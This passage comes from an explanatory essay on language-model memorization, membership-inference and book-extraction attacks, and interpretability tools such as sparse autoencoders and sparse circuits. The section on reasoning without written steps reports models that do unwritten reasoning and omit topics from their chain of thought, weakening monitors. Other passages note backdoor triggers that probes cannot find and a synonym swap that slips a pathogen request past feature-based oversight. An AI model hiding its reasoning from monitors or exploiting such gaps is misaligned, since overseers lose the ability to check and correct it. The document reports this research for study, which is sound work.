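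The theorem assumes normally distributed measurements, and the advantage rises steadily only once the model has more than about twice as many parameters as training examples. Below that point, adding parameters makes the attack harder, because predictions for new people are very erratic. Tan and colleagues saw the same upward trend in experiments with several more complex models. They also found that ridge regularization, a standard penalty on large parameters, made membership inference easier in their linear setting. So developers cannot assume that a technique that prevents overfitting also protects privacy.

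The same group later qualified its conclusion in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*. They varied the width of neural networks that classified images, sorted shoppers by their purchases or translated text. When they stopped training at the point of best accuracy on held-out data, wider networks were generally more accurate and easier to attack. When they instead stopped training each network as soon as an attacker reached a chosen level of success, wider networks made fewer errors at the same level of privacy and were harder to attack at the same accuracy.

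The explanation resembles Song and Ye's. Wider networks memorize faster than narrow ones, but they learn the general structure of the data faster still. A developer who stops training early enough can keep most of the general knowledge and avoid much of the memorization. With longer training, the attacker's advantage sometimes kept rising after accuracy on new data had stopped improving.

Size is still a risk if the developer doesn't adjust for it. For logistic regression, a simple classification method, the group proved that membership inference becomes perfect as the number of parameters grows relative to the data, at any fixed strength of ridge regularization. The researchers also don't claim that the benefit of large regularized networks is universal, but they did find it in networks trained with differential privacy. Bombari and Mondelli's theoretical work on private overparameterized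 models is consistent with that finding.

### A scaling law for membership inference

Language models trained on huge datasets differ from the overparameterized models in those theorems. Morris and colleagues looked for a rule that would cover both by training models of several sizes on different amounts of text and running the usual loss-based attack on them. The attack's success depended mainly on the ratio of the model's capacity to the number of training examples.

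To test the rule, they used it to choose training sets that should give particular scores for two larger models, with 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters. The table gives the results, with capacity converted into bits per token at 3.6 bits per parameter. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Capacity per training token | Predicted score | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 bits | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
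| 1.1 bits | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 bits | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The predictions were accurate at both ends of the range and too high in the middle, where the score changes fastest. One model was more than twelve times as large as the other, but their scores were similar whenever they had the same capacity per token. A larger model is easier to attack than a smaller one trained on the same data, but not if its training set is proportionally larger.

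The attack was already little better than guessing at half a bit per token. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model has about 0.002 bits per token, over 250 times less. The rule therefore predicts that this kind of attack will fail on an average passage from its training data, and Morris and colleagues expect the same of other current language models. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2024 study with consistent results, in which attacks on the Pythia models barely beat random guessing. They attribute this to the size of the training set, the models seeing most of it only about once, and the difficulty of defining a non-member when so many texts are near-duplicates.

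### Low averages and whole books

Google's own measurements show that some newer models memorize less than older ones. For *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company sampled more than 700,000 documents from its training data, gave its models 50 tokens from each and checked whether they produced the next 50. The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models reproduced the text far less often than earlier Google models. An automated detector found no personal information in the passages they did reproduce.

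A later Google report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes a similar decline in Gemma, Google's family of openly downloadable models, and attributes it to changes in architecture and training methods. Many other things changed from one model to the next, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of size. Google also says it got better at removing duplicates from the data for Gemini 2.5, which may well have contributed. But the figures show that models can improve without memorizing more.

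A commercial model can memorize nearly all of a book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They measured how much of each book the systems reproduced almost word for word, counting only passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The longest passage, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 9,070 words.

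Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Guessing cannot explain matches of this length. As a check, the researchers tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after the systems' training data ended, and failed on all four systems.

These were extreme cases. The researchers mostly chose books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorized by a Llama model, and most of their attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. They ran the systems with different settings, so the percentages can't be used to rank the companies. Newer models have replaced all four. A low percentage can still be a lot of text, since the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced came to about 3,700 words.

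Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced three quarters of a novel, although it belongs to a family that Google found to memorize much less than its predecessors. Both results can be true because Google's is an average over 700,000 sampled documents, and a famous book is such a small part of a training set that memorizing all of it hardly changes that average. Storing a novel of 100,000 tokens would also take only about 300,000 bits, slightly less than the ten thousand phone numbers, if knowledge of English left 3 bits of uncertainty per token. Popular books probably appear many times in training data, in full copies and in quotations, so training favors storing them.

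### Whose data is at risk

The same reasoning applies to people. A model that exposes one record in ten thousand has an average extraction rate of only 0.01%, but if its training data covers 50 million people, it exposes 5,000 of them. The theorem by Tan and colleagues and the scaling law by Morris and colleagues both describe average risk, so neither guarantees any particular person's privacy.

Repetition puts some people at higher risk, for example when many websites copy the same address, and unusual content can too. A model can predict a typical sentence fairly well from general knowledge, so it has less to memorize than it does for an unusual name or a rare combination of diagnoses. This is probably why the small model in the experiments by Morris and colleagues reproduced a Japanese passage when given a single token, since most of its training text was in English.

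No one can yet reliably predict which passages a large model will memorize. Biderman and colleagues describe attempts to do so from smaller models or from the large model partway through training, but the forecasts were not accurate enough. A developer therefore cannot simply train a small model, see what it memorizes and remove only those passages before training a large one.

Even the average risk can be high in fine-tuning, which often involves small sets of sensitive records. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, tried to identify the texts used to fine-tune various models, with access to both the original and the fine-tuned versions. Their attack scored 0.908 for transformers, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, and between 0.936 and 0.972 for three models with other architectures. An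 attacker who wanted to be almost certain could set a stricter threshold. When only one in a thousand texts that weren't used for fine-tuning was wrongly flagged, the attack still identified 17% of the texts used to fine-tune the transformers.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 10,000 patient notes of 500 tokens each, using an adapter with 10 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, the adapter can hold 20 million bits, or 4 bits for every token in the notes. That is about 2,000 times the capacity per token that Meta's model had in its initial training. It is also close to the level at which Morris and colleagues could identify training passages almost perfectly, though this comparison is rough because they trained their models from scratch. Even an adapter a hundred times smaller could hold about 6,000 ten-digit phone numbers.

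## What makes a model opaque, and whether size is the cause

A model's capacity does not determine how hard the model is to read. Opacity is at least four different faults, and making a model smaller could reduce some of them and worsen others. In the third step of the four-step claim, opacity is a single fault caused by memorized data. People more often complain that networks with billions of parameters are too big for anyone to follow, which also treats opacity as one fault.

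### Four kinds of opacity

A model can be opaque because its features overlap in superposition, which may leave no neuron with a clear meaning. Even if an overseer can identify the features, the model may still be opaque because its computation is spread over thousands of connections that contribute to a single answer. Similarly, each line of a long tax return is easy to understand, but nobody can explain the final figure in a sentence.

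An explanation can also be wrong about the model, because interpretability tools often describe a simplified substitute for part of the network, and the substitute may behave differently from the original. A false explanation can be worse than none, because the overseer has no reason to keep looking.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model works out the answer in its activations instead, the written steps contain nothing for an overseer to check.

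Secrecy is a separate problem from opacity. A company that keeps a model's weights to itself prevents outsiders from studying it, but publishing them would not explain how the model works. The weights and training text of the Pythia models are public, and researchers still cannot explain most of what those models do. A bank might keep secret a six-number credit-scoring rule that its own staff understand completely. A law could force either organization to disclose its numbers, but the model's developer would have no full explanation to provide.

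### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, but five properties of a text are worth recording: whether it is in French, contains a date, contains computer code, includes a recipe or mentions a dog. With one neuron for each property, the layer could record only two. With superposition, it can record all five. The two activations define a point on a plane, and each property has its own direction on that plane. In the order listed, the directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

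Later layers can test for a property by measuring how far the point lies in that property's direction. A French text with none of the other properties scores 1 for French, cos 72° (0.31) for each of the two neighbouring properties, and cos 144° (−0.81) for each of the other two. If later layers ignore every score below 0.4, they detect only French.

| Properties present | French | Date | Code | Recipe | Dog |
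|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| French and date | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| French and code | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A French text with a date also gives the right result, but a French text with computer code does not. The directions for French and code are 144 degrees apart, so they largely cancel, and their sum points exactly in the direction for a date. Later layers would then detect a date the text does not contain and miss both the French and the code.

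This arrangement is useful only if the features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. If each of the five properties occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in about one text in 1,000, and only half of the possible pairs cause a false reading. Recording five properties with an occasional mistake is then better than recording two perfectly. If each property occurred in 30% of texts, nearly half of all texts would have at least two, and the errors would probably outweigh the benefit of recording the extra properties.

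The first neuron's activation is 1 for French, 0.31 for a date or a dog, and −0.81 for code or a recipe. Because it responds to all five properties, it has no single meaning. Each property is instead represented by a direction across both neurons. In a real model, nobody knows in advance what the directions are or how many exist, and if Henighan and colleagues are right, some of them may represent single training examples.

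### Sparse autoencoders

To find the directions, researchers train a second network on the activations of the first. The most common kind is a sparse autoencoder, which computes

f = φ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, f is a much longer list of feature values, and ĥ is an approximation of h computed from f. The function φ sets most feature values to zero, for example all the negative ones. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ so that ĥ comes close to h while only a few features are active at a time.

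For the pentagon, a good autoencoder would have five features, one for each direction, and every entry of b₁ would be −0.4. A French text would give the French feature a value of 0.6 and leave the others at zero, and W₂ would scale the 0.6 back up to 1. Real autoencoders are much larger. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, used 12,288 features to describe 768 activations, with about 32 active on each token. A program can then label each feature by summarizing the texts that activate it. A transcoder works similarly, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it imitates a step of computation.

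Researchers usually judge these tools by how accurately they rebuild the activations and how few active features they need to do it. These goals conflict, because using more features makes it easier to rebuild the activations accurately. Even a good score on both doesn't prove that the model uses those features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers known failures, including features that never activate, duplicated features, and features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

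### A synonym test

If a feature's label describes what the model is doing, the feature should usually stay active when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five small open models, including GPT-2 and a version of Meta's Llama. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If 11 of the 20 features stay, the lists together contain 29 different features and the index is 11/29, or about 0.38.

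When one word was replaced with a synonym, the average overlap across a model's layers ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, or roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features, depending on the model and the tool. In the worst layer for GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, the overlap was 0.27. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the averages fell to between 0.13 and 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 features. The worst-case overlap is no higher than these figures and could be lower, because another synonym might change more features.

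Ladner and Althoff give an example of a request whose leading features concern cultivating a pathogen. Replacing one word with a synonym changes the leading features to ones about workplace culture. An overseer who relied on the features would block the first version and allow the second, although both ask for the same thing.

The tools are only partly responsible. The one-word changes altered the model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, and an accurate description of a fragile model should change when its predictions do. A dictionary synonym can also be wrong for its context.

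Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the mismatch directly. They used methods adapted from software verification to calculate the largest possible difference between the tool's output and the model's own activations, across a region of activations around a sentence. In GPT-2 the mismatch grew in later layers, and they think it arguably became too large for the features to support meaningful interpretation. Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders to reduce the mismatch lowered the guaranteed limit on this difference by about 90%. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive rewording. They attribute this mainly to the model's own fragility, so an overseer could have a fairly faithful tool and still get unstable readings.

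### Simple features and large circuits

Researchers increasingly treat clean features as a sign that a model's computation will be easy to trace. Elimadi tested this by training two copies of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model, on the same billion tokens. One copy received ordinary training. The other received adversarial training, in which a program slightly alters the numbers that represent each token to raise the loss, and the model learns to predict well despite these changes. Both copies completed sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to" with the right name more than 99% of the time.

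The adversarially trained copy, which Elimadi calls robust, had simpler features. Its autoencoder rebuilt the activations slightly more accurately, and 1,196 features were active in the name task, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the standard copy. Elimadi then searched each copy for the smallest circuit that could do the task. Elimadi tested each circuit by replacing the signals on all connections outside it with signals from a sentence in which the names were swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's normal performance that the circuit then recovers.

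| Faithfulness required | Connections, standard copy | Connections, robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The copy with simpler features needed about twice as many connections as the standard copy to reach 70% faithfulness, but an eighth as many to reach 95%. The standard copy needed about half of its 32,491 connections to recover 95% of its performance.

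The evidence that the two kinds of simplicity conflict is weak because it comes from below 85%, and Elimadi doesn't count anything under that level as a true circuit. Above it, simpler features and smaller circuits went together in the other robust copies too, and after training on a second collection of text. But the number of features didn't reliably predict circuit size. Having a quarter fewer features went with no reduction in circuit size at 85% and a very large one at 95%. Elimadi tested only a limited set of circuit sizes, so matches in size are approximate, and only the name task allowed a fair comparison between copies of equal skill.

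### Sparse weights in wide networks

Sparse autoencoders try to untangle a model after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained models in a way that left less room for tangling. In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to every activation in the layer's input, and almost all the weights are nonzero. The researchers started with a dense network and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually keeping fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many unrelated computations.

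The models learned to predict Python code. To compare them with dense models, Gao and colleagues used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other component at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance, which showed that the model depended on it.

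The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in an early layer detects any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention component uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark.

For another task, the researchers used a circuit to predict a mistake they had not yet seen. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. The circuit estimates the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is much stronger evidence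 for an explanation than a plausible label on a feature. However, each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time, and the researchers had picked tasks that looked simple.

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the models. When they kept the total number of weights fixed and allowed fewer to be nonzero, the circuits got smaller but the model got worse at predicting code. When they widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. A wider network spreads the same number of connections over more neurons, so each neuron has fewer. This fits the pentagon example, where five neurons could hold the five properties with no overlap.

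Small circuits are only indirect evidence that a whole network is understandable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore studied single weights across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, matters around words for speech, such as "called" and "shouted". They tested each rule on new text. A rule passed if switching the weight on only where the rule applied restored most of the lost performance, and switching it on everywhere else restored little. Rules that covered more than half of all positions did not count.

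In the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed, compared with 0.4% in a small Pythia model. For two models with the same architecture, both trained on children's stories, the figure was 9.6% in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one. These two give the fairest comparison because the others learned from different kinds of text. The sparse story model also has far fewer weights to explain, with only about 20 nonzero weights for every 1,000 in the dense model. About 18 of those 20 have no reliable rule, compared with about 985 of the 1,000.

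Even so, most of the working weights in the sparse models remain unexplained. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight does.

The method is far from practical use in a leading model. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while commercial language models have billions. They describe sparse models as "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. AI chips are fastest at multiplying full matrices and gain little from scattered zeros. As a possible workaround, the researchers trained sparse models to imitate existing dense ones layer by layer, with preliminary success. An overseer would then again be explaining a substitute and would have to check that it matched the original.

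### Reasoning without written steps

Developers commonly use one AI model to read another's chain of thought and watch its actions, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). This oversight requires no understanding of features or circuits, but it works only if the monitored model has to write down the steps that matter.

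A standard transformer can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token, because the activations pass through its layers once. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back and continue from there. Models therefore tend to write out their reasoning on long problems, where people can read it, but stronger models can now do more before they need to write.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report for AISI, finds that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed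 problems of about 6 minutes at most. These times estimate the difficulty of the problems, not how long the models took.

This trend follows a model's skill at prediction more directly than its parameter count. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when they have lower perplexity after their initial training. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits, so a loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Larger models usually have lower perplexity, but more data and better training methods also reduce it, so a small recent model could do more unwritten reasoning than a larger, older one.

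Architecture also affects opacity. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the link with perplexity and cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times, which adds computation per token without adding parameters.

Models can also leave things out of their written reasoning. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting a topic when told to, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, compared models of different sizes within two open families. Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, though the gains tapered off, and longer reasoning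 reduced control. An earlier OpenAI study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), found that longer written reasoning is easier to monitor. A developer may therefore be able to recover some oversight by having a model write more, but its answers would be slower and more expensive.

### Which kind of size matters

Ordinary scaling increases the number of neurons, the number of working connections, skill at prediction and, usually, the computation spent on each token. The experiments suggest that these changes affect opacity differently. Adding neurons makes a network easier to interpret if the number of working connections stays the same. Adding working connections to a network of fixed size makes it more capable but harder to interpret. Better prediction and more computation per token both let a model do more reasoning without writing it out, whatever its parameter count.

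Parameter count alone explains little about how opaque a model is. Elimadi's two copies of GPT-2 Small have the same number of parameters, yet their circuits differed eightfold at the strictest level. In the synonym test, GPT-2, the smallest of the five models, had both the lowest and the highest average overlap, depending on whether the tool was a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder.

Just making a dense model smaller would leave its features fewer dimensions to share, so they would overlap more unless the model also learned fewer of them. The smaller model would probably do less unwritten reasoning, but mainly because it would be less capable.

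Greater capacity also doesn't necessarily make a model harder to interpret. In a weight-sparse model, both the positions and the values of the nonzero weights can carry information. If a developer widens the network until it has ten times as many positions but keeps the number of nonzero weights the same, the position of each nonzero weight can encode up to log₂ 10, or about 3.3, extra bits. Widening the network in this way made Gao and colleagues' models easier to interpret and also raised the limit on what they could store, though training may not use all of the added capacity.

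## Whether memorized data makes a model harder to interpret

The third step of the four-step claim is that memorized data makes the inside of a model unreadable. The best evidence for this is a 2023 attempt by Google DeepMind's interpretability team to work out how a language model recalls one simple kind of fact. The team found where the recall happens but not how it works, and argued that pure lookup may have no explanation of the kind they wanted. Researchers have since explained how some small networks store facts, so memorized data is not always hard to interpret.

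### How a model recalls an athlete's sport

A Google DeepMind team studied how Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They picked 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and gave the model prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". By switching off parts of the network, they traced the lookup to five early MLP layers containing about 50,000 neurons. Attention layers before these combine the first name and surname, and after them a weighted sum of the activations is enough to read off the sport. On their own, the five layers identified the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of names.

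The layers have to respond to combinations of names, because they cannot tell real players from invented ones by adding up separate evidence from each name. Suppose a model gave every first name and every surname a score for basketball and added the two. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball, would have the same combined total as the invented players "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", because both pairs use the same four names. A model that scored both real players highly would therefore have to score at least one invented player highly too.

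The simplest way to do that is with neurons that each recognize a full name. For example, a neuron that receives 1 for "Michael", 1 for "Jordan" and a constant −1, and turns negative totals into zero, is active only when both names are present. If the model used such neurons, each could supply every stored fact about an athlete at once, without help from other layers. The experiments contradicted this. Cutting the connections between the five layers damaged recall, and a neuron's importance for one fact about Michael Jordan hardly predicted its importance for another. In the neurons that acted most directly on the answer, typically only about 23% of the special response to a full name arose in the neuron itself, and the rest came from earlier layers.

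The team then considered a two-stage process in which early layers would scramble each name into a unique code, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembled Michael Smith, and later layers would match the codes to sports. A scrambled code carries no information about the sport, so the sport should have been unreadable at first and then appeared suddenly. Instead, it became gradually easier to read across the layers. The layers did make the names somewhat less alike, so the idea may be partly right, but the team found a looser version of it very hard to confirm or rule out.

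One neuron was partly interpretable. Its activation separated baseball players from other athletes with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is random guessing. Holding the activation at its average raised the model's loss on baseball players by 70%. But the neuron also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping". The team also trained small networks to store arbitrary labels for pairs of integers, and found them no easier to interpret.

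### The argument that only the table explains a lookup

The team's general argument runs as follows.

1. In a pure lookup task, no general property of the input predicts the answer.
2. A circuit explanation needs intermediate steps that represent general properties relevant to the answer.
3. A pure lookup therefore has no circuit explanation, and the only full account of it is the table of inputs and answers.

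Under this argument, features can be meaningful but irrelevant to the answer. For example, the information that an athlete's first name is George remains present through all five layers, but it doesn't help predict the sport.

The team also points out that any network, even one that has learned a general rule, can be described one example at a time if its list of inputs is finite. For a list of 1,500 names, each neuron amounts to a column of 1,500 numbers, and the network adds up these columns until the right sport has the highest total for every name. When a network has learned a general rule, some columns also have a short description, such as "vertical edge on the left". The team argues that no short description exists for a pure lookup.

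Recording which of three sports an athlete plays takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so the whole table of athletes takes about 2,400 bits (300 bytes), or less if one sport is much more common than the others. Each of the 50,000 neurons has 2,560 incoming and 2,560 outgoing weights, for a total of about 256 million. At 3.6 bits per weight, the five layers could hold about 920 million bits, nearly 400,000 times the size of the table.

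The amount of data in the table is therefore unlikely to have caused the failure. A more likely reason is that the same neurons hold many other facts in superposition, and 1,500 examples are too few to determine what 50,000 neurons do.

Even if the argument is sound, it gives little support for a joint remedy. A developer could remove every private record from the training data and leave the athletes' table intact, because widely known facts like those in it barely count as memorized for privacy purposes.

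### What the table leaves out

For some purposes, a table is enough of an explanation. If someone asks why the model answered "basketball" for Tim Duncan, it may be enough to say that the model has stored that answer. An auditor could check all 1,500 entries in a few days. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold as much information as 6.7 million such tables. Nobody could read through that many, but people could search them as they search an encyclopedia. In practice, though, no one has the full table for a language model, and to write it down, someone would first have to know every question to ask.

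A more basic problem is that a network also produces outputs for inputs outside the table. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) tested what memorizing networks do with new inputs. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. They then trained 20 networks on the same random labels from different random starting points.

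All 20 networks learned the labels almost perfectly, so they had stored the same pairings of photographs and labels. As training went on, they grew more confident about new photographs but disagreed more with one another. The label a network gave a new photograph depended on the network's starting point, and over many starting points every label was equally likely. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed about new photographs.

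If all the networks had labelled each new photograph by copying the label of the most similar training photograph, using the same measure of similarity, they would have agreed on the new photographs too. An overseer with the complete table could predict the networks' answers to the 50,000 training photographs but not to any others, so the table does not fully explain a memorizing network. This makes memorization a bigger problem for interpretability than Google DeepMind's argument implies, because even someone who accepts the table as an explanation would still have to explain the rest of the network's behaviour.

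The networks did not store the entries independently of one another either. The number of passes needed to learn an example fell as the training set grew, whereas with independent storage it would have stayed the same. By the researchers' fitted formula, a network needs about 59 passes to learn 95% of 3,125 randomly labelled photographs, but about 36 to learn 95% of 50,000. The number fell even when the images were random pixels with nothing in common, and Attri and Guth have not identified the cause. They also leave open whether facts in language models behave the same way.

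### Facts that partly follow rules

Recalling a real fact is rarely pure lookup. Google DeepMind notes that the end of an athlete's surname gives some information about their sport, and that the name's cultural origin may too. Facts about the same person can also predict one another. For example, someone born in Lyon probably speaks French, so a model can use less capacity by storing the birthplace and language together than by storing them separately.

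Suppose a rule based on names picked the right sport 70% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two sports. The information left to store would fall from 1.58 bits per athlete to about 1.18, and the table would shrink from about 2,400 bits to 1,800. If the rule were right 95% of the time, the table would shrink to about 500 bits. A circuit explanation could cover the rule, but the exceptions would still need a table. The team judged that clues in the athletes' names were much too weak to account for the model's accuracy.

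Even the exceptions may depend on general computation. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studies models that learned addition from a training set containing some wrong answers and eventually memorized those answers as well. It compares each model's neurons before and after the memorization. The memorized errors came mostly from shifts in the activity of neurons that already took part in the addition. When the researchers restored the earlier activations in the MLP layers, the models lost most of the memorized errors and solved every new problem correctly. Understanding how such a model adds would therefore help someone understand how it stores the exceptions.

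### Reading a fact without tracing its lookup

An overseer may not need to know how a model looked up a fact. If a model advises against a drug, the overseer wants to know which facts about the drug and the patient it relied on, and how it combined them. How early layers retrieved each fact matters about as much as how a hard disk finds a file. Google DeepMind's team similarly recommends treating the lookup as a closed box and studying how later layers use its output.

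This approach works only if people can read what comes out. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested this with linear probes, simple formulas that predict a property from a model's activations. They trained one probe for each kind of fact, such as a person's occupation, and applied it to the activations at the last token of a name. They tested the probes in three models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using facts that the model knew about names the probe had not seen. The probes ranked the right answer first, out of the whole vocabulary, in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

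A person can read many facts from a model without knowing how it retrieved them. But the model may not use every fact that can be read from it, and a probe finds only the kinds of facts that someone thought to look for. The second limit matters for backdoors, which are trigger phrases that an attacker plants in the training data to make a model misbehave. A backdoor is a kind of lookup entry, and an overseer who doesn't know the phrase cannot train a probe to detect it.

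Google DeepMind also suggests using influence functions, which trace outputs to training examples, to study why a model gives an answer instead of how it produces it. Influence functions would add little for a network trained only to reproduce a known table, because the overseer already knows which entry each answer came from. For a language model, they might show that a wrong answer about an athlete came from a satirical article. The overseer could then correct the training data.

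### Lookups that researchers have explained

Ravfogel and colleagues also explained a case of pure lookup. They trained single-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each fact belonged to one of up to 16 relations, similar to "birthplace" or "occupation", and within a relation every subject had a different, randomly chosen answer. With 16 relations, there are 65,536 facts, and storing them takes about 690,000 bits, nearly 300 times as many as the athletes' sports.

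A transformer first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. In these networks, a subject's embedding became roughly a sum of parts, each encoding the answer for one relation. The MLP picked out the part that matched the relation in the question, but held none of the facts itself.

The researchers tested this account by changing the part of an embedding that belonged to one relation. The network gave the new answer for that relation and largely kept its answers for the others. The researchers then froze the MLP, drew a new set of random facts and used a formula to write them into the embeddings. Without more training, the network answered many questions about the new facts correctly, which would have been impossible if the MLP had contained a table of the old facts. When the embeddings were too small for all the facts, 84% to 89% of the errors were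 of the kinds the account predicted. The most common error was answering a different question about the right subject, such as giving someone's birthplace when asked for their occupation.

The claim that a pure lookup has no circuit explanation is therefore too strong. Only the training data can explain why a particular subject goes with a particular answer, but the steps that find and select the answer are few and clear. Google DeepMind excludes features that already represent the answer from its argument, since those normally appear only after the lookup. In these small networks, the embeddings contain the answers from the start, so there is little lookup left to explain.

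Real names usually take up several tokens, so no single embedding can hold all the facts about a person, and early layers have to assemble them. Google DeepMind could not explain this step. Ravfogel and colleagues have causal evidence only for their small networks. For real language models, they have shown that the answers are readable but not that the same mechanism produces them.

The experiment also shows that the same memorized data can be easy or hard to read, depending on where the network stores it. When the researchers fixed the subjects' embeddings at random values, the networks could still learn all the facts, but they had to store them in their other weights and needed larger embeddings (512 numbers instead of 128 for 16 relations). Probes could then read nothing about the answers from the embeddings.

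Some networks are designed to keep their stored patterns readable. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) examines a dense associative memory, which classifies an input by comparing it with a set of learned patterns. Assigning each input the label of its nearest pattern reproduces about 98% of the network's classifications.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, worked in the opposite direction and wrote down the weights of an MLP that stores a given list of facts, with no training. The layer compares a query with every stored input and adds up the stored outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs are more similar. Recall fails when the other facts together outweigh the right one. They also proved that anyone can rewrite an MLP of a common type exactly in this form:

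MLP(z) = (1/F) Σ yᵢ K(xᵢ, z)

Here z is the query, x₁ to x_F are example inputs, yᵢ is the layer's output for xᵢ, and K is a similarity measure that depends on the layer's weights and the chosen examples.

The formula works for any sufficiently varied set of inputs, including inputs that were never in the training data, so it is not a general method for interpreting memorization. Like the columns of numbers in Google DeepMind's argument, it describes the layer exactly without showing what the layer has memorized.

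A statistical account can be informative without locating any single fact. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) analyses a single linear layer that turns d numbers into d numbers. In a simplified version of the problem, the layer can store p associations until p log p reaches d²/2. The theory also predicts the overall pattern of the learned weights. Google DeepMind had suggested looking for this kind of collective structure when the individual steps have no meaning.

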